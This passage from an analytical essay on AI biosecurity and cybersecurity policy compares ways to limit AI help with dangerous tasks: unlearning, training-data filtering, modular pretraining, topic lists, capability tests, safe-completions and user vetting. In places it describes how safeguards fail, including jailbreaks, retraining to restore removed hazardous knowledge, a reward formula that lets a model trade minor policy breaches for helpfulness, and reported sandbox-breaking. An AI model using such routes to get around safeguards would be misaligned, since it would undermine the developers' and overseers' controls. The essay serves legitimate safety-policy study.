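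After unlearning, one model's score on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Its average score on a general test of 57 subjects fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within that test, though, it did far worse on introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the unlearned material, while it kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

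Filtering the training data stops a model from learning a subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a program then set aside every training document that contained at least two of the terms. These made up about 8% of the main collection. The strictest filter discarded all of them. A milder one, which they used for the last part of training, used a classifier to discard about half.

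On the harder of two tests of hazardous biology, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology. They tested ordinary biology with school and college questions but left out virology because it overlaps heavily with the hazardous questions. The results therefore don't measure how much useful virology the models lost, which is what a vaccine developer would most want to know.

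Filtering whole documents wastes harmless text, because a long article can be discarded over one hazardous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a safe stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. During training, they either left those tokens in the text without training the model to predict them or replaced them with a blank marker.

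The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. A model trained with the blank markers predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

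All filters make mistakes. A third approach is meant to make those mistakes matter less by confining a subject to parameters that the developer can later delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia, with a small part of it reserved for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched those parameters off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they deleted the reserved parameters by setting them to zero.

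This method removed more knowledge of biology than discarding the biology articles did. It also removed more than a stricter filter that discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well, and it preserved more knowledge of those three neighbouring subjects. It needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general knowledge.

Unlabelled text did less damage than we might expect, because the model tended to store what it learned from such text in the reserved part anyway. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model but left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of it. These models were tiny, however, and too weak for tests such as WMDP to be informative.

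Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, and the developer can switch off any of them. One training run can therefore replace training many filtered models. When they labelled only half of the training data, switching off the modules still removed much more of each subject than filtering did.

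### Why a common step is harder to remove

Each of these methods depends on identifying the text it should act on. Hazardous biology has technical terms, and more than nine in ten training documents contain hardly any of them, so a list of those terms can sort most documents. But the words people use for troubleshooting, such as "check", "failed" and "again", are common in all kinds of text. Shilov and colleagues relied on Wikipedia's subject labels, which include one for biology but none for troubleshooting.

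Context helps a classifier with ambiguous words. Rathi and Radford point out that "virus" may be a medical or a computer security term, depending on the text around it. They also wanted their classifier to mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". "Insert the" is the procedural part of that phrase, and only "catheter" makes it medical. A classifier for procedures in general would have to mark "insert the" wherever it appeared, including in instructions for changing a battery.

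Common steps are also much more widespread than any dangerous subject. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 1% deal with a hazardous subject and 30% show somebody troubleshooting. Suppose too that a filter finds 98% of the documents it is looking for. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake.)

| | Hazardous subject | Troubleshooting |
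|---|---|---|
| Documents that contain it | 10 million | 300 million |
| Documents the filter removes | 9.8 million | 294 million |
| Documents the filter misses | 200,000 | 6 million |
| Share of all training documents lost | About 1% | About 29% |

The troubleshooting filter removes more than a quarter of the training data but still misses six million examples of troubleshooting. A stricter filter would miss fewer, but Rathi and Radford found that stricter filtering made models worse at everything.

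Even a perfect classifier might mark the wrong text. Rathi and Radford trained theirs to find tokens about medicine, as a proxy for tokens that make a model better at medicine. They acknowledge that it may miss some influential text because the text isn't obviously related to the subject. This matters little for facts about a disease but could matter a great deal for troubleshooting, because a model could learn to test one explanation at a time from detective stories, chess commentary or car restoration forums.

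Earlier research had found that filtering out toxic text didn't reliably make models better behaved, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for scientific and technical knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, whereas general tendencies need no precise knowledge. Their explanation suggests that filtering would also work poorly for the know-how behind a common step, because a model can learn it from almost any part of its training data.

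Roland and colleagues tested their method on children's stories sorted by topic. One topic they removed, "A Deadline or Time Limit", is the closest thing in these experiments to a common step, because a deadline might appear in a story about anything. After the removal, the model still predicted those stories as well as the ordinary model did 61% of the way through its training. This only hints that common know-how is hard to remove, because the model was very small, and much of what such a model learns from any story is how sentences work. Roland and colleagues also warn that when an unwanted ability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly.

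Removing a subject also removes some know-how. A model that has never read about a particular family of pathogens has also never read about how experiments with them go wrong. Of the levels of description used for the lentil soup, the model loses the details of the step but keeps the label and the general method. That may be a good result for safety policy, since people whose projects failed have often lacked specific knowledge.

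### Does hazardous knowledge come with general ability?

One finding seems to imply that even knowledge of a particular subject can't be removed cleanly from a model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general capability. Among 26 chat models, this measure accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. On tests of weapons-related knowledge, where knowing more counts as less safe, the more capable models got worse safety scores.

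Ren and colleagues found a correlation between general capability and hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't show that developers can remove this knowledge only by making a model worse in general. They compared existing models, most of which had presumably been trained on similar mixtures of text from the web. A model that learned more from such a mixture would learn more of everything in it, including the hazardous parts. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when a developer changes the mixture.

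In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data matched the unfiltered model on general tests but did much worse on hazardous biology. Roland and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the models were, the further the filtered ones fell behind on the removed subjects, while they stayed close on everything else. Rathi and Radford found the same for medicine. One likely reason is that a small model mostly learns how language works, which it can do from any text, while a large one also learns things that only specialist text contains.

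Skill at taking tests may also explain some of the original correlation. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They dropped about a third of the questions from one of their own tests because three other models had guessed the answers from the options alone. More capable models are probably better at such guessing, which would make them seem to know more about hazardous biology than they do.

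Common steps are probably tied much more closely to general ability. Tests of maths and reasoning largely measure whether a model can carry out a procedure, notice a mistake and correct it. A model that had lost the ability to troubleshoot would do badly on them and be of little use to a programmer or a nurse.

### Working it out again

One objection to removal is that a sufficiently capable model could reconstruct what it never read. Neighbouring subjects contain fragments of the missing one, and the model could piece them together with the same reasoning that makes it useful. Rathi and Radford think the trend could eventually reverse, with very large models learning a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip past a filter. The results can't rule this out, because the largest model that any of these researchers trained on filtered text had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small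 by current standards.

How much a model can reconstruct should depend on the kind of knowledge. Someone who reasons well and knows some physics can work out that a large pot of soup cools slowly, but not when the next train leaves for Leeds. Much of experimental science is like the train time, because people learned it by trying things and recording what happened. General methods are the easiest know-how for a model to work out by reasoning, and also the hardest to filter out. A developer who removed them at great expense might find that the model had worked them out again.

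A model may also not need to remember a subject if someone supplies the text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave their models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and apply the passage. Additional training that disrupted the models' processing of hazardous text largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried. They note that anyone who can find such a passage could read it without a model's help. That is less reassuring when a beginner has the right paper but doesn't understand it, because the model's general skills would help him use it.

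### Retraining, and what removal still achieves

Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can also train the model further on the missing subject, and unlearning offers little protection against this. In the experiment with Wikipedia, a model made to unlearn biology with a later version of the WMDP team's method relearned it after training on 13 million tokens of biology. The model with the deleted parameters and the one with the strictest filter each needed 92 million. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of text related to hazardous biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

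They admit that 300 million tokens is not a lot, and that someone able to retrain a model for a short time could usually continue for longer at little extra cost. They expect the text to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and collections cost over $200,000 to produce, and they cover only fairly harmless substitutes. But nobody has measured how much dangerous text an attacker would need, and the cost of the technical work is falling. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that filtering the training data of an open-weight genetic model slows attackers down without blocking them, and that AI coding agents make retraining easier for people with less expertise.

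Slowing attackers down is still useful, above all for open-weight models, whose developers can't add a classifier after release. The knowledge in the model at release is one of the few things they control. Some attackers will lack the money, data or patience to restore the missing knowledge, and others may make mistakes they can't detect. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered their training data for harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

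Removing a common step would hinder attackers less than removing hazardous biology does. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the hazardous biology did not return, because Wikipedia has too little of it. But ordinary text is full of people planning, buying things and finding faults. If a model had lost its troubleshooting skill, a company that adapted it to answer customers' questions would probably restore much of that skill without meaning to. An attacker could probably do the same with any collection of repair manuals.

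## Should rules be aimed at common steps, dangerous subjects or capabilities?

Rules for AI models will probably work best if they restrict particular steps within dangerous subjects and leave common steps unrestricted elsewhere. The argument for restricting common steps in general is respectable, but its premises are hard to satisfy together. The main alternatives are listing dangerous subjects, judging what a model enables people to do, and relying on defences outside the model.

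### The argument, premise by premise

The case for restricting help with common steps has four premises:

1. The same steps recur in many dangerous tasks.
2. AI models help people materially with those steps.
3. Attackers could not easily get that help elsewhere.
4. The harm prevented would exceed the ordinary work lost.

If all four are true, one rule could hinder many kinds of attack, including some that a list of known dangers would miss because nobody has thought of them yet.

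The premise that the same steps recur across dangerous tasks is doubtful because most of the similarity is in the labels. A biologist's "acquisition" and a fraudster's "resource development" have little in common beyond getting what you need. Defenders of the premise can reply that methods do recur within a field. For example, Anthropic's published list of hacking tasks that it wants Fable 5 always to refuse includes evading security software and setting up servers for an attack. An extortionist, a saboteur and a spy might each need both. The premise is therefore reasonable for one field at a time, but the argument loses much of its appeal if a single rule can't cover hacking, fraud and biology together.

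Whether AI helps materially is disputed, because in the eight-week laboratory trial beginners with AI completed the central tasks no more often than beginners without it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, also judges that human scientists are still ahead in physical grounding and "tacit experimental understanding". But the models in that trial are now old, and King describes AI agents that carry out common steps such as planning, using tools, noticing errors in intermediate results and changing course. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

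That conclusion is about the whole task, so it doesn't show that help with common steps is decisive. Anthropic says the limiting factor for new weapons is rare expert talent, which it thinks Mythos 5.1 cannot yet replace. If this is right, people who want to make a new weapon are held back by a lack of expertise that is much rarer than skill in troubleshooting or planning.

AI may also help more with some common steps than with others. King thinks science suits AI partly because nature, unlike a business rival or an enemy, isn't trying to deceive anyone. We might therefore expect models to be more useful for troubleshooting an experiment than for hiding a project from police and inspectors, who change their methods. Models' success at hacking, where defenders do try to mislead intruders, suggests that this is only a tendency.

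For general advice, the premise about substitutes is the weakest, because many textbooks contain such advice. Even for hacking, help is often easy to find elsewhere. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same software flaws. Fable 5 had demonstrated how to exploit only one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

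Some help is scarce, though. In biology, Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". In security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one company tried Mythos 5.2 alongside other leading models. One in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found had been missed by all the others. But each example involves expert work within one field, so they support restricting that work and give little support to a rule about common steps.

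Scarce help also tends to become easy to get. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Its example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would get a high rating if the model had found the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could, but the same finding today would get a rating of zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A rule that depends on help being scarce therefore needs regular review.

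The benefit of withholding AI advice depends both on how much it would help attackers and on whether they can get similar advice elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advice on some step would raise each of ten attackers' chances of success by two percentage points. If none of them can get similar advice elsewhere, withholding it prevents 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 successful attacks on average. If eight of them can, it prevents only 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The loss to lawful users doesn't shrink unless they too have good substitutes.

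Critics of the last premise can say that restrictions weaken society's protection as well as hindering ordinary work. When the US government's order took Fable 5 away from everyone in June, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed out that the same tools can aid defenders and attackers. If a rule prevents a hospital's security team from getting help to find a flaw, it helps any attacker who later finds that flaw.

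The reply is that some harms are so large that preventing even a small chance of them justifies a great deal of inconvenience. Anthropic used this reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The reply is good where a catastrophe is possible, but it doesn't justify refusing to help a mechanic with a gearbox, because that adds inconvenience and prevents hardly any harm.

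The premises are also hard to satisfy together, because whether each one holds depends on how specifically we describe the step. "Change one thing at a time" is useful in nearly every dangerous project, but anyone can find that advice, and almost everyone who needs it is harmless. A diagnosis of why a particular experiment on a dangerous pathogen failed is hard to get elsewhere, and few people have a lawful need for it, but it is useless to someone writing ransomware. A more general step recurs in more dangerous projects, but it is also easier to learn elsewhere and more widely needed for lawful work. The argument is most convincing for a step between these extremes, such as troubleshooting experiments on dangerous pathogens, but there it supports a rule limited to that subject rather than one covering troubleshooting in general.

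### Lists of dangerous agents and topics

Governments have long regulated dangerous biology with lists of pathogens, so a laboratory manager can look up an organism to see whether the rules apply. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) advise against using lists to decide which AI models are dangerous, though they accept that such clear boundaries make policies easy to follow.

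Pannu and colleagues argue that a list can't anticipate new technology. Biologists increasingly use parts of organisms to produce new traits, so a dangerous result may not match any name on the list. They also argue that lists can be falsely reassuring, because people who rely on them may stop looking for threats that aren't listed. They would still keep lists for controlling access to whole organisms, for example in export controls. This seems right, because an inspector can identify the organism in a parcel, while advice about one organism may apply to many others.

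Numerical thresholds have similar strengths and weaknesses. In 2023, a US executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training took more than 10²³ calculations. Anyone who knew how many calculations a developer had used could tell whether the rule applied. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a more efficient developer might build an equally dangerous model below the threshold. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

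A list of topics for a chatbot can be more flexible than a list of pathogens. A safety classifier learns from examples, so it may block a question about an unlisted virus if the question is similar to those it was trained to block. But this works only if the request reveals its subject, and the weapons developers in Yemen avoided revealing theirs. If the chatbot's developer broadens the topics to catch more unfamiliar threats, the classifier also blocks more harmless questions, as biologists discovered in the summer of 2026.

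### Judging capabilities instead

Pannu and colleagues want developers and governments to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. The tests would cover whether a model could enable, accelerate or simplify the creation of something that spreads and could cause a pandemic, or a similar disaster among animals or plants. The ability to help someone make pathogens spread more easily would count whichever pathogen was involved, so the tests could reveal a threat that nobody had listed.

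A capability in this sense is a dangerous result, whereas a common step is a means to almost any result, good or bad, so being able to find out why an experiment failed would not be on the list by itself. Pannu and colleagues also give priority only to harm on the scale of a pandemic. They argue that testing for every possible misuse of biology would take too much effort, and that toxins and pathogens that don't spread between people can do only limited damage. They want regulators "to use a scalpel rather than an ax". Their proposal is for AI models that work with biological data, so a developer would need other rules for fraud, hacking and most poisons.

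A rule that ignores smaller harms would miss attacks like Aum Shinrikyo's, which killed people and injured thousands with a nerve agent that could not spread from person to person. But a narrow rule that evaluators can apply well may prevent more harm than a broad one that they can't, especially while few people know how to do these tests.

A bigger difficulty is that a developer can't decide which requests to block just from knowing what a model can do. If a test shows that a model could help someone start a pandemic, the developer knows that it should add safeguards, but still has to decide whether the model should answer a particular virologist's question. In practice, the developer turns the test result into a list of topics for a classifier, and this list has many of the same problems as other lists.

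Capability tests are also hard to interpret near the threshold, sometimes even for the company that set it. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for help with new weapons, but said it held this view "with some uncertainty". It sensibly kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

### Putting the defence somewhere else

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers cannot prevent most misuse by changing the model. Their best example is phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails altogether.

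They make the same point about biology. Most questions that a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it never helped one. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be "downstream", where attackers try to use what the model has given them. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

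Engineers use "downstream" slightly differently. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream safety" to mean assessing a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Upstream safety is about the model apart from any one use, for example whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

Part of the 2024 argument is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the pathogen. Models can now help with much more than finding information. The argument's main point, that a model lacks context, has lasted better because it doesn't depend on how much the model knows. A more intelligent model can make better guesses about a request for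 a price quote, but it still can't tell who will receive the goods.

In a short reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements don't help. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also think companies can detect misuse more easily by reviewing accounts afterwards than by judging each request as it arrives. Most of the disagreement is about how much to rely on each kind of defence.

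The answer should depend on the step. Downstream defences depend on someone other than the attacker noticing something. In procurement, a supplier can check the customer, and in money laundering, the money passes through a bank. Troubleshooting often offers no such opportunity, because a person fixing a failed experiment may deal only with whoever gives the advice. If troubleshooting is also the common step most likely to stop attackers, downstream defences are weakest where they would be most useful. This is probably the best reason for models to withhold some troubleshooting help on the most dangerous subjects, even though they lack context.

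The downstream view is compatible with thinking that AI is powerful and important. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, of which alignment (making models behave as people intend) is only one part. They put resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, at the centre and consider it the most neglected part.

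If they are right about availability, a company that restricts its own model mainly gains time. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to improve vaccines, screening and software. Those improvements can take years, while a developer can change a classifier in weeks, so dropping the restrictions before the other defences are ready would be unwise.

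### Where developers have drawn the line

Anthropic's rules for biology combine capabilities with subjects. With Fable 5, Anthropic went from blocking a narrow set of weapons questions to blocking nearly the whole field, because of who might use the model and what it could do. In effect, Anthropic used the model's capabilities to decide when to tighten its rules, but chose what to block by subject. It has since narrowed the subject, though according to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks.

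Its rules for cybersecurity depend much more on steps. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories by comparing what they offer attackers with what they offer defenders:

- **Prohibited uses** offer attackers far more than defenders, or could do very great harm. Writing ransomware is one.
- **High-risk dual uses** are dangerous but also part of the daily work of security professionals, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it.
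- **Low-risk dual uses** mostly help defenders, such as finding flaws that other models can already find.
- **Benign uses** have little potential for abuse, such as installing security updates.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests as a safety margin. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful high-risk requests differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It plans to block high-risk requests until it is better able to give access only to people it knows to be trustworthy.

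Common steps appear on both sides of this line. Debugging, the programmer's form of troubleshooting, is benign, but debugging malicious software is prohibited. Anthropic therefore restricts troubleshooting according to what the person is trying to fix, which works as long as the classifier can identify it. Planning for a disaster is benign. Anthropic prohibits concealment from security software because it is common in real attacks and can do so much harm, although defenders, as Anthropic acknowledges, regularly use it too.

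The clearest line between two steps in the same field separates finding a software flaw from exploiting it. On Fable 5, Anthropic allowed some searches for flaws but tried to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. It also blocked the development of exploits, which are programs or techniques that use a flaw to break in. With Fable 5.1, it began to let everyone search source code for flaws, according to the system card, even though the model was better at hacking than Fable 5. It has continued to block exploit development on both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

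The two steps are treated differently because a defender who learns of a flaw can fix it, often without writing an exploit, while an attacker has to exploit it to do any damage. Anthropic notes that security professionals have long believed that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. The US government has taken the same view.

This works less well when repairs are slow. A commentator quoted by SecurityBrief US says that a serious flaw found by the model takes about two weeks to fix on average, whereas Mythos Preview built working exploits from a disclosed flaw in less than a day. The commentator says of this gap that "no classifier closes it." An attacker could find a flaw with Fable and develop the exploit with something else. The line therefore offers most protection where exploiting a flaw is still hard without a leading model, and Anthropic's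 tests suggest that some flaws are not hard to exploit without one.

Even so, the line seems reasonable. If Anthropic also blocked the search for flaws, attackers with other tools would keep finding them, and many defenders would lose their best way to find them first. The line does hinder professional testers, who sometimes need an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are separate tasks, and someone who wants the flaw fixed usually needs only the first. It would be hard to separate out a similar part of laboratory troubleshooting that mainly helps people with honest aims, because someone who learns why an experiment failed has usually learned most of what they need to make it work.

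In *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), the AI security company Irregular argues that any refusal policy will block some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones, and that developers should explicitly weigh those errors against each other. It suggests considering how likely people are to use an answer for harm, how technically advanced the request is, what the developer knows about the user, and the timing. Depending on these factors, a developer could allow the request, refuse it, or do something in between, such as allowing it and monitoring what follows.

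The advice about technical difficulty applies most directly to common steps. Irregular thinks that basic techniques, roughly those an undergraduate would learn, carry little added risk because many people need them and anyone can find them elsewhere. Expert techniques are harder to find and fewer people need them, and most of those people work for organisations that a developer can check. Irregular thinks that judging techniques by their difficulty could also be useful for chemical and biological subjects. For troubleshooting, this test would let everyone have the general method and put conditions on expert diagnosis.

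The test has a weakness in biology, though, where beginners may fail at basic laboratory work because they lack undergraduate knowledge. An independent expert may also have no employer for the developer to check.

Rules can take timing into account more easily in computer security than in biology. Irregular suggests that a model might refuse to write an exploit for a flaw that has only just become public but help with an old one that most organisations should already have fixed. The closest equivalent to a software update in biology is a vaccine, which takes much longer to develop and distribute, so information about a new pathogen can remain dangerous for much longer than information about a software flaw.

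Developers can also block fewer lawful requests without changing what their rules prohibit. Pogorelec reports that in early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. The reduction was smaller in biology, perhaps because research biology gives a classifier fewer clues about which requests are harmless.

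The table compares the main options. The scores are rough judgements that assume a developer applies each rule competently. Restricting particular steps within a dangerous subject has no serious weakness in any column, though it is not the best option in any. The same is true of judging requests by technical difficulty. A developer could combine the two by restricting only the expert steps within a dangerous subject, and can use downstream defences alongside any of the other options.

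| Option | Clarity | Coverage of new threats | Loss to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common steps in every field | Low: almost any request could count | High in principle, if the classifier could recognise harmful requests | Very high |
| A short list of agents or weapons topics | High | Low | Low |
| A whole subject, such as biology | Fairly high | Medium: covers new threats within the subject | High in that subject, low elsewhere |
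| Capabilities that could cause a pandemic | Low for individual requests | High for pandemics, none for smaller harms | Low to medium, depending on the safeguards that follow |
| Particular steps within a dangerous subject | Medium | Medium | Medium, mostly among specialists |
| Technical difficulty, as Irregular suggests | Medium | Medium: covers new expert techniques but not new uses of basic ones | Low for most people, higher for experts whom nobody can vouch for |
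| Downstream defences | High where a checkpoint exists | Medium: poor for steps done in private | Spread thinly over everyone who passes the checkpoint |

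## How can help with common steps be given under conditions?

A developer has options between answering everyone in full and refusing everyone. It can leave out the most dangerous details, give them only to people it has checked, or answer and then review the person's requests as a whole. Sellers can also check who is buying the materials that a dangerous project needs. These measures complement one another because each relies on different information: what an answer contains, who is asking, what else they have asked, and what they are trying to buy.

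### Limiting the detail

OpenAI used to train its models to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how easily this can fail. OpenAI's o3 model was given two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that asked more bluntly. A method that relies so much on wording is particularly weak for common steps, because people with good and bad purposes word those requests in much the same way.

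Safe-completions, the training method OpenAI used for GPT-5, focuses on the safety of the answer rather than the question. The test in its policy is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, and the factors to consider include procedural guidance and troubleshooting. For example, the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work but may not give usable instructions. If a user says outright that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even a general explanation. When GPT-5 received the engineering version of the fireworks request, it declined to give the figures, explained why, and offered to draft a list of questions for the equipment's supplier.

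During training, the model writes answers and other AI models score them. The reward for each answer is

reward = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it keeps to the policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose full instructions are very helpful but forbidden (h = 1, s = 0), and a bare refusal is safe but nearly useless (h = 0.1, s = 1). They earn 0 and 0.1. A general explanation that breaks no rule and helps somewhat (h = 0.6, s = 1) earns 0.6, so training pushes the model towards answers of that kind. But an answer with slightly too much detail might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, and would then earn 0.63. (These scores are invented.) The formula lets a model trade a minor breach for extra helpfulness unless the scoring punishes minor breaches heavily.

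To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects and had an AI model grade the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly mild.

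It also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on malicious requests, on a four-point scale. The scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to an answer that only offers safety information, so much of the gain may come from better-explained refusals.

The improvement was smaller on 620 prompts related to biological risk, where the two versions were equally safe and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful. OpenAI's released models differed more. Among the answers that graders judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so its training in safe-completions explains only part of the difference.

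Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe and 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other version's 30% of the time, with the rest ties. OpenAI chose these reviewers for their record on general office work. They may not have noticed when a plausible technical detail was the one an attacker lacked.

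This approach may help explain an odd result in the Shanghai test, where GPT-5.4 answered most of the harmful questions but gave the least harmful answers of any standard model. It suits common steps because most people who ask about them need only the general method. For example, a baker whose loaves fail in a bigger oven does not need details about pathogens.

Giving only the general method does little for specialists, who usually know it already. A virologist who asks why one experiment failed and receives a paragraph on good laboratory practice has in effect been refused. This objection holds unless the developer has another way to give specialists the missing detail once it knows who they are.

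Some people may object that on a few subjects even a general answer reveals too much. A developer can keep refusing in those cases but make the refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by adding explanations and safer alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Vetting the user

Vetting gives a developer facts about a person that a request can't supply, which is why Anthropic concluded that frontier biology is safe to offer only to trusted users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* quotes the company's September threat report, which describes the scientists as using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development." The word "could" is important because, if the company had known more about the scientists, it might have been able to help some of them and would have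 had better grounds for stopping others.

OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes of this kind. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for using its mainline models in biology. A separate programme covers GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for the life sciences and described in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology safeguards on several Claude models.

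| Programme | Who is eligible | Checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose research purpose fits their mission | Identity, affiliation and authority to apply; questions about internal controls; more documents on request | Mainline models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | At first, US business customers; since September 2026, eligible organisations worldwide | Review of public benefit, governance and security | A specialised life sciences model |
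| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals; in September 2026, US organisations only for Mythos | Vetting by Anthropic, which worked with the US government to enrol the first participants | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

All of these arrangements still limit what users can do. OpenAI lists the approved uses, which include vaccine development, laboratory support and supervised teaching, and each customer is limited to the uses it described in its application. In a related programme for selected institutions, OpenAI lets its models give more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks anything associated with making weapons. Anthropic keeps all its safeguards outside the life sciences in place.

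How much users gain from vetting depends on their work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted-access model scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, while Fable 5.2, the same model with the public safeguards, scored 74.6%. A scientist whose work resembles that test would gain almost nothing from vetting.

For protein designers, by contrast, permission to use a good model for the task probably matters more than access to the best one. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein design test, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% when Anthropic switched off its safeguards. Anthropic could therefore help many researchers by loosening the safeguards on its Opus models for them, even if it kept Mythos for a few.

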